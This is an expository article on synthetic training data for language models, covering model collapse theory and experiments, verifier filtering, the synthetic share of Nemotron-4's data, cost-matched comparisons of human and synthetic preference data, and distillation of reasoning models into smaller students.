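Model collapse is easiest to see in a model much simpler than Llama. Take a normal distribution with variance σ₀². Draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, discard the old one and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood fit computes the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is a little too small on average. After t generations, the expected variance is

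E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, about 99% is left.

The mean also drifts, because the average of each set of samples differs slightly from the mean of the distribution that produced it. The expected squared error of the mean after t generations is [1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ] σ₀², or 63% of the original variance in the example with n = 100. The final distribution is therefore usually too narrow and has the wrong mean.

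Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average shrinkage but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

The variance can vanish even though its average doesn't change, because random changes multiply from one generation to the next. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Over many generations, the variance becomes enormous in a few runs, which keeps the average constant, and shrinks in nearly all the others. With n = 100, a typical run has again lost nearly two-thirds of its variance after 100 generations.

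Larger samples slow model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) showed that the error stays bounded if the number of samples grows fast enough with each generation. For unbiased estimates, it must grow faster than in proportion to the generation number. In one example where only the mean is unknown, doubling the sample each generation keeps the final error at no more than twice that of the first fit.

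### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data and often has little variety. Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them, and the next model can't learn cases that are missing from its data. For example, an event with a probability below 1 in 10,000 appears less than once, on average, in 10,000 samples.

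They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it on the real articles, then had it continue each 64-token passage and used the continuations as the next training set, repeating this for nine generations. Fine-tuning on real text had reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 34. In later generations, it rose again by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the increase in perplexity was minor.

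The team generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favours common phrasing from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of random sampling alone.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned a different assumption, that each generation's data replaces everything before it. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. Prediction error rose with each generation when the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, but stayed level or fell when they kept both. More data alone didn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large sets that left out the original stories still got worse, though more slowly.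 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so a fixed source from outside the loop preserved quality even though humans hadn't written it.

They also proved the difference for linear regression. With d input variables, T examples per generation and noise variance σ², the error after k generations is

- σ²d / (T − d − 1) × k if new data replaces old data;
- σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) if data accumulates.

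The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its initial value if new data replaces the old, and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Data from generation i makes up a fraction 1/i of the training set when it is added, and squaring the error turns that into 1/i². *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result beyond linear regression.

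A model's error can increase even when it is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated images of faces, the models kept broad features but lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave a model worse than one trained only on the real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stronger theoretical result, in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

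Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows forever, vanishing variety and the loss of rare cases. For example, in an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose and then levelled off, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. They argue that the catastrophic forms mostly depend on deleting all earlier data, which developers have no reason to do, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more concern.

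Training one model on another's output doesn't necessarily cause collapse either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model collapses if a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source, which is a model cut off from any stable data. A student trained entirely on synthetic data doesn't collapse if its teacher learned only from stable sources.

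### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

The experiments so far used the generated data unfiltered. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a verifier, which may be a person or another model, rejects some of it. In their linear model, the verifier has its own approximate idea of the right answer, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic example only if it lies close enough to what θ_c predicts. After k rounds, the trained model θₖ satisfies

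E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise, where 0 < ρ < 1

The first term shrinks every round, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model then converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change θ_c. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model can improve at first, because filtering removes random error, and then level off or get worse as it takes on the verifier's bias.

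Their experiments fit this account. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score improved to 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weak verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. A small language model that summarised news articles also improved over several rounds of filtering before levelling off. But its verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, so every round added human information.

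*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering shifts collapse towards the verifier's errors but does not eliminate it. This still helps, because developers can measure those errors on test cases kept out of training.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested what happens when the generator is also the verifier. Over five rounds, they fine-tuned four coding models on 5,000 of their own programs at a time. Some versions had no filter. Others used a fixed external check, either that the program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, the model ranked its own programs, by how probable it found them or by whether it considered them good or bad. The table gives the share of HumanEval+ programming problems solved, using the best filter of each kind:

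| Model | Start | No filter | External check | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every version ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. They also prove that filtering by a model's own scores has no effect if the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. In the clearest case, a model's approval of its own programs rose while their correctness fell.

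Yet self-scoring did better than the external checks for three of the four models in the table, probably because the external checks were weak. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer. For Qwen in the fifth round, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but the model's test score fell by almost three-quarters. The experiment shows that an external check isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing, but leaves open how the models would have done with filters that tested for correct answers.

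### What carries over to alignment pipelines

The assumption that each generation discards all earlier data mostly doesn't hold in alignment. ALMA restarted from the base model every round and kept all its earlier examples, while Nemotron-4's second round used a checkpoint that had trained on more text. In both cases, the model could still draw on what it had learned in pre-training. Human ratings added information, as did known solutions for Nemotron-4. The loops were also short. Nemotron-4's data came from two successive generators, and ALMA ran ten rounds of generation.

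Much of the theory also measures success by how closely a model reproduces the original data, but developers use alignment to change what a model writes. For example, they intend a tuned assistant to stop continuing a question with more exam questions, even though this reduces the variety of its output.

The loss of rare cases does carry over. If a topic accounts for one in 50,000 of a generator's prompts, a random batch of 50,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Once the topic disappears, later generators may not produce it again unless a seed mentions it. Alignment pipelines add to this loss by favouring probable or highly rated answers. NVIDIA generated Nemotron-4's dialogues with greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely next token, and ALMA kept one answer in 200. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when new data replaced old, quality fell faster if models sampled more conservatively.

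The results on imperfect verifiers apply most directly to current pipelines, since nearly all of them filter their data. The results are reassuring for arithmetic, where verifiers are mostly reliable. For open-ended conversation, they suggest that repeated rounds of training will move a model towards its judge's preferences. A developer who measures progress with a similar judge may then see the model's scores rise every round, whether or not its responses improve.

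A chain of models can also extend beyond one developer's loop. NVIDIA's recent models learn from other companies' models, which may have learned from the output of other models. Because many developers don't publish their training data, it can be hard to tell whether such a chain leads back to stable sources.

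## How much of the data is synthetic, and how it compares with human data at equal cost

NVIDIA's figure of over 98% synthetic data for Nemotron-4 340B is a share of training examples. It doesn't measure how much of the content of those examples came from people, or how much of the data budget went to human work. Human examples are far more expensive than generated ones, so a developer can use very few of them and still spend much of the budget on human data.

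### Reconstructing the 98% figure

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* doesn't show how the percentage was calculated, but it gives the size of each dataset. The developers used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 800,000 code examples and 200,000 general ones, then used 160,000 preference pairs for DPO and 300,000 for RPO. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct*, the percentage covers all these stages.

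The table below is a reconstruction from those rounded numbers, not NVIDIA's own calculation. It assumes that the totals include the 20,000 human examples.

| What the count includes | Total examples | Human | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 1,460,000 | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| All four, if every DPO pair is also an RPO pair | 1,300,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| No code, both preference sets | 660,000 | 3.0% | 97.0% |
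| No code, only the larger preference set | 500,000 | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The two preference sets probably overlap, because NVIDIA seems to have drawn them from the same pool and only loosened the quality filter for RPO. Even complete overlap would hardly change the synthetic share. Excluding code, which makes up over half of all the examples, has a larger effect and lowers the share to about 96%. That exclusion is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know how the model learned to converse.

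The count also gives every example equal weight, but NVIDIA trained the model once on the code examples and three times on the general set. The 10,000 human examples made up 1.0% of the fine-tuning examples. If they were all in the general set, they made up 2.1% of the examples the model processed during fine-tuning, counting repeats.

Comparable figures for commercial models are rare, and Bengio and colleagues note that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent. Among open recipes, the synthetic share varies widely. UltraChat is 100% synthetic, and ALMA, with about 9,000 labelled seed examples and half a million generated ones, is at least 98% synthetic. In the instruction data based on Islamic ethics, only 19.5% of the answers came unaltered from a model.

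### Human work inside synthetic examples

People also produced much of the raw material for the examples that NVIDIA counts as synthetic. It includes:

- real users' requests, from the LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT collections;
- mathematics problems and their solutions, from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH;
- web pages from the C4 collection;
- topics and keywords that the developers collected by hand, and hand-written examples of requests that a model can't fulfil;
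- the ratings behind the reward model, which ranked most of the preference pairs.

The percentage of data that is synthetic depends on which human contributions count as annotation. NVIDIA counts HelpSteer2 examples as human-annotated, although people only rated the answers. A preference pair built from a GSM8K problem presumably counts as synthetic because NVIDIA's pipeline assembled it. Models wrote the pair's two competing answers, but a person wrote the question and the solution used to determine which answer is correct. That person may well have done more work than someone who rated an answer in HelpSteer2.

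NVIDIA also added existing datasets to teach particular skills. They include PRM800K (mathematical solutions in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong), FinQA (questions about financial documents), and other human-annotated questions about texts and tables. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* doesn't state how many examples came from each, or whether they account for the 10,000 human-annotated examples used in fine-tuning.

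The reward model was trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples and ranked most of the 300,000 RPO pairs, so each example influenced up to 30 pairs on average. This uses human judgment efficiently, but it also spreads the annotators' mistakes.

### What people supply in 2026

Models wrote nearly all the answers in the fine-tuning data that *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes. The mathematics data alone contains 3.7 million of these answers, all from versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. People contributed mainly to the problems, and NVIDIA's developers get several examples from each one. To train a specialist reasoning model, they kept 95,164 mathematics problems and generated 545,431 solutions that a judge model accepted, an average of 5.7 per problem. They got 82,737 examples from 5,751 proof problems, over 14 per problem, by having a model write proofs, check them, and then check the checks.

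Hardware design is an exception. A set of about 1.2 million examples teaches the model to write code that describes digital circuits. The developers started from existing open-source designs and had models write the specifications, so the prompt is synthetic and the correct answer is based on the original design. For debugging tasks, models inserted realistic errors into a design, and the original served as the solution. Working backward from the answer is useful where good finished work is easy to find but clear task descriptions are not.

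NVIDIA also bought harder-to-find material. Its developers worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, then had the models MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 carry out the searches. For office work, they used assignments from the data company AfterQuery that resemble those in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. An assignment might include several reference files and require a spreadsheet or a report. The training data came from several attempts at each assignment by a strong model, which *Nemotron 3 Ultra* does not name.

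Training that drew on this material raised the main model's GDPval score from 28.9 to 46.7. That stage of training used the strong model's attempts as well as the assignments, and it also covered other subjects, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the assignments alone.

### DeepSeek's claim for synthesized tasks

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, concludes that improvements in the scale, variety and verifiability of the company's synthesized data and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training. The developers deliberately used no new post-training algorithms and concentrated on making training tasks.

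Each task has three parts: a problem, an environment in which an agent can work on it, and a system for checking the result. DeepSeek trains its model to build such tasks, rewarding it when they are difficult and free of serious flaws. For programming tasks, several agents share the work:

1. One agent checks that a software project runs in an isolated container and allows automatic testing. It then chooses a starting point in the project's history, and designs the task and the points to test.
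2. Another sets up the project, writes the tests and removes any traces of the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector looks through the task and the attempts for errors, unfair tests and opportunities to cheat.
5. If the inspector finds problems, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through inspection again.

This data is synthetic in a broader sense than Nemotron-4's, because models now build the environments and tests as well as write text. It still starts from human activity. The programming tasks come from popular public code on GitHub and from sessions in which employees and outside partners used DeepSeek's models. For other kinds of work, employees and partners volunteer records of their routine use, and employees report failures. The pipeline imitates the software tools in these records, then recreates the failures for the model to practise on.

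The claim compares data with algorithms, not synthetic data with human data. It's plausible, since the developers kept the method largely fixed. But they also scaled up reinforcement learning, and their graphs show scores rising as training continues. More tasks make longer training worthwhile, so the effects of data and computing power are hard to separate. The gains also don't show that DeepSeek could have done without the human sessions, which the pipeline uses to find where the model fails in real use.

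### Spending on human experts

Companies still pay for human data, even with synthetic data available. Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits professionals to write training data and evaluate models. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million for those six months. Some of that money pays for evaluating models rather than training them.

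In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argued in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an interest in that being true, but Mercor's revenue suggests that developers agree with him for now.

The work of producing human data has changed since contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project after AI had automated much of her field. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. One task took several hours. The client cancelled the project without warning within days of her joining.

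Such lists, called rubrics, make up for the lack of a verifier in work such as financial analysis or advertising. A rubric gives an LLM judge specific points to check, so a developer can use a few hours of an expert's work to grade thousands of generated answers.

Expert time is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys. Sellers in China ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A full recording of someone doing a work task can cost around 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500).

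Expensive data sold as human-made may still be synthetic. The same article mentions reports that vendors had experts vouch for synthetic data, and that model developers blacklisted suppliers after testing the data. A developer who pays for human data may therefore need to check whether people made it, as well as whether it helps.

### What $1,000 buys

Researchers comparing human and machine labels have usually used equal numbers of examples. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues that compared human and AI feedback this way. Other early work found that language models could match or beat crowdworkers at labelling text, for much less money. In 2023, Kang and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget was better spent on human labels or on distilling a larger model. Banerjee and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, believe they are the first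 to compare human and synthetic preference data at equal cost.

Banerjee and colleagues priced every human preference pair at $1.30, the low end of what a 2022 Anthropic project paid per conversation. Crowdworkers in that project tried to provoke harmful answers from a model. They were paid at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or between $1.30 and $1.55 each.

An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated the synthetic pairs. For helpfulness, it wrote a conversation from a random persona and then two versions of the final answer. For summarisation, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the response with the most votes became the chosen one. At commercial prices for running these models, a pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation.

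| | Human | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per pair | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Pairs for $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| Pairs for $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |

For the same money, a developer gets about 127 times as many synthetic helpfulness pairs as human ones, and 67 times as many summarisation pairs.

Judging accounts for nearly all the cost of the synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. If the judge had voted twice on each pair instead of 32 times, as in NVIDIA's early method, each pair would have cost less than a tenth of a cent, and $1,000 would have bought about 1.3 million pairs. The labels would have been less reliable, though perhaps not by much, since on average about 92% of the 32 votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority.

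### Results at each budget

The team ran SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs for three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), with budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They added a $13,000 budget only for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs, to see whether it would catch up. They ran everything twice with different random samples.

Each trained model answered 2,048 test prompts. Another judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with the human-preferred answer in the test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

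Most of the improvement in helpfulness from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, two of the models levelled off and Olmo got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The best human dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, barely changed the models' helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

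On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before this training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
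| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The researchers suggest that training on a few examples disrupted Qwen's existing skill, and that improving on it took more examples. A developer who spent $7,800 on this data would have ended up with a model about as good as the one they started with.

On the summarisation test, the synthetic examples were more useful one for one, so price can't be the only reason for the result. The first $100 bought about 5,200 synthetic pairs, which produced most of the synthetic improvement and a larger improvement than 10,000 human pairs did.

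The human datasets also differed greatly from one another, and how people judged the answers evidently mattered more than the fact that the judges were human. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset lowered all three models' helpfulness. Its labels come from Reddit scores, which reflect humour and visibility as well as useful advice, and its answers are forum comments, not replies from an assistant. Removing low-confidence pairs and restricting the topics didn't solve the problem. In HelpSteer3, by contrast, annotators followed written guidelines to compare answers from assistants.

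### Mixing the two

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, putting 95% to 99% of it into human data. They chose such lopsided splits because synthetic data is much cheaper. Spending 90% of a budget on human helpfulness data still leaves about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one.

Mixing human and synthetic data almost always gave a worse average result than using the better source alone, and sometimes a worse result than using either alone. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% for every mixture, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. The researchers suggest that each source dilutes the other.

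When 99% of the helpfulness budget goes to human data, the remaining $130 still buys about 12,700 synthetic pairs, enough on their own for much of the improvement that synthetic data can provide. Adding 9,900 human pairs should then have improved the model further. The more likely explanation seems to be that the two sources teach different styles of answer, and that training on both at once gives the model an inconsistent target.

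The experiment covers only mixtures in which both kinds of pair train the model directly. It doesn't test the approach of Nemotron-4 and ALMA, whose developers used human ratings mainly to train the model that judged the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether small amounts of targeted human data could raise the limit reached with synthetic data.

### How far the comparison holds

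Apart from its price, the human data was at a disadvantage at low budgets because the models trained on it received few weight updates. All the models trained for two passes in batches of 16, so 76 pairs gave only about ten updates in each stage, and 769 pairs gave fewer than a hundred. The 9,800 synthetic pairs that $100 buys gave over 1,200. Ten updates hardly train a model, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about the quality of the examples. More passes over the small human datasets would have been a fairer test, although they would also have increased the risk of overfitting.

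The study has no helpfulness results between $1,000 and $13,000, so the budget at which human data catches up on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen could be anywhere in that range.

The synthetic data had another advantage on helpfulness because the researchers modelled it on the Anthropic dataset that supplied the test prompts. They showed the generator a sample conversation from that dataset, then filtered its output to match the dataset's lengths. The finished conversations averaged 180 tokens, the same as Anthropic's, while HelpSteer3's examples averaged 1,052. A matching format wasn't enough by itself, since models trained on Anthropic's own human-labelled data did worse in the main results than those trained on HelpSteer3, although, according to an appendix, the researchers used Anthropic's dataset only for testing and as a template.

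An LLM judge decided every result, and it may favour the kind of answer that another LLM judge selected for the training data. The researchers partly addressed this by using judges from different companies. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but 100 comparisons are too few to rule out a modest bias towards one kind of training data.

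Models trained on synthetic data gave much shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3 (82 tokens on average, compared with 288), so a preference for long answers can't explain the helpfulness results. For summarisation, the judge had instructions to reject any summary that was longer than the post or repeated itself, even if it covered more. Models trained on human data wrote summaries more than twice as long as those trained on synthetic data, so they may have lost some comparisons because they failed to stop. But models trained on the mixed data wrote the shortest summaries of all and still did worse than those trained on synthetic data.

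The comparison leaves out costs on both sides. The synthetic price excludes the cost of training the Tülu and Qwen models, which learned partly from earlier human data. A developer who can download both models for free can reasonably ignore that cost, but an estimate of what society spends to replace human labels should include it. The human price excludes recruitment, management and quality control. Neither price includes training the final model, which takes far longer on 98,000 pairs than on 769.

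One 8-billion-parameter model generated all the synthetic data, and a second model labelled it, so the early plateau may reflect the limits of those two models. A stronger generator, or several different ones, might keep improving the student for longer, at a higher price per example. The trained models were also small, and the researchers updated only a small set of added weights, so the results may not carry over to a model of Nemotron's size.

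### The human share measured in money

At these prices, a rough estimate puts the synthetic share of spending well below 98%. At $1.30 each, Nemotron-4's 20,000 human-annotated examples would cost $26,000. At one to two cents each, the other 1.44 million would cost between about $15,000 and $28,000. Human work would then make up 1.4% of the examples but roughly half to two-thirds of the cost.

NVIDIA's actual costs were certainly different, because its generators had far more than 8 billion parameters and its annotators rated each answer on five attributes. Still, the calculation shows why a developer's spending on people can stay high while the human share of its examples shrinks.

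The human labour in the fixed-budget comparison was cheap. At $400 an hour, $1.30 pays for less than 12 seconds of a lawyer's time. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range covers crowdwork, not the expert work that developers now buy. An 8-billion-parameter model can replace a crowdworker's opinion about which of two chat replies is more helpful, but their study did not test whether it could replace a lawyer's list of what a sound contract review must contain.

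## Training smaller models on generated data

The generator in that fixed-budget comparison was about the same size as its students. Developers more often use a much larger teacher, because they want a model that is cheap to run and keeps as much of the teacher's ability as possible. How much it keeps depends on the form of the data and on how well the teacher suits the student.

### Text and token probabilities

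A teacher model's answers are usually easier to learn from than web text. A forum page about a geometry problem may skip steps or include several wrong attempts, while a good teacher model writes out the solution in order and in a consistent format. This probably matters most for small models, which have little capacity. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text, cites a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which mixing seven parts of junk with one part of useful data cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

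A student can train on the teacher's text or on the probabilities behind it. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 94% and "Sydney" 4%. When training on text, the student receives only the token that the teacher wrote. The loss for that token is

−log p(y)

where y is the teacher's token and p(y) is the probability that the student gave it. To match the teacher's probabilities, developers use this loss instead:

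−Σ q(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token. The student now also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible continuation than "seven". Averaged over many samples from the teacher, the loss on text approaches the loss on probabilities, so text carries the same information with more noise.

Training a student model to match its teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities. Companies that sell access to models such as ChatGPT may return only text, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues noted in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The student and teacher also usually need the same token vocabulary. Most open projects train on the teacher's text instead, which avoids both problems.

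### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca nearly tied with its teacher after training on only 52,000 examples, which made imitation look like a shortcut. Other groups soon tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's output. Zhou and colleagues list training costs of $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and under $100 for Koala, a Berkeley model of the same size. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

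Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training their own imitation models. They gathered ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT, and trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

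On benchmarks, however, imitation didn't improve the base models' results in general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes made them worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. For example, one model explained an improvement to a learning algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong throughout. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

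Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these pairs brought the student model's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. This suggests that a student can gain ability as well as style if the data covers that ability. The researchers thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous imitation dataset or better base models. By 2025, developers had larger datasets and much better base models.

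### Learning from reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large model that writes long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek used the model to generate 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on those examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems.

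| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

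The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. But this student was far behind GPT-4o in science and programming. The 70B student did best of the students in science, though it trailed the 32B student on AIME. Reasoning methods seem to transfer to small models more easily than knowledge does, which partly agrees with the 2023 findings.

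DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level through reinforcement learning alone. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model this way for more than 10,000 steps, and the result solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Distillation produced the better model and used less compute. However, the teacher was a much larger model that had acquired its skill through reinforcement learning, so distillation can pass an ability on to other models, but one model still has to learn it first through compute-intensive training.

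It isn't clear how much of this success came from the traces themselves. Unlike a finished answer, a trace breaks a hard problem into steps that a small model may be able to follow one at a time. But DeepSeek also had better base models and many more examples than the 2023 imitators, and it concentrated on subjects with checkable answers.

DeepSeek released the distilled models but not their training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) worked out an open recipe for such data in *OpenThoughts*. They ran over 1,000 experiments, and in most of them they changed one step of the pipeline and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. They scored each resulting model on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

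Some of the results go against common practice. Taking programming questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, while spreading the same number over 16 sources gave 36.4%. Sampling 16 answers per question worked about as well as collecting new questions, so the team had an easy way to enlarge its dataset. Filtering the answers brought no clear benefit. For mathematics, keeping only answers that a GPT model had verified gave 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for a random selection of the same size.

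This last result is surprising, given how many pipelines discard wrong answers. A trace with a wrong final answer may still contain a lot of sound reasoning, and a strict check can remove the hardest questions. The result may not apply to data without reasoning traces, because a short answer that gets a fact wrong contains nothing else useful.

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7B student. It also beat NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-8B, which averaged 53.2% after training on 3.9 million examples and reinforcement learning. The three models started from different base models, so these margins aren't purely due to data.

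### When a stronger teacher is worse

Guha and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, then tried two others. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, trained better students, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. The students' average score rose by 1.9 points when QwQ-32B replaced DeepSeek-R1 in answering the programming questions, and by 2.6 when it did so for the mathematics questions.

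Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced students that scored more than 10 points lower than DeepSeek-R1's, so weaker models aren't better teachers in general. QwQ-32B may have had an advantage because it and the student are both Qwen models, so its writing style was probably closer to the student's. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this similarity from the effects of other differences between the teachers.

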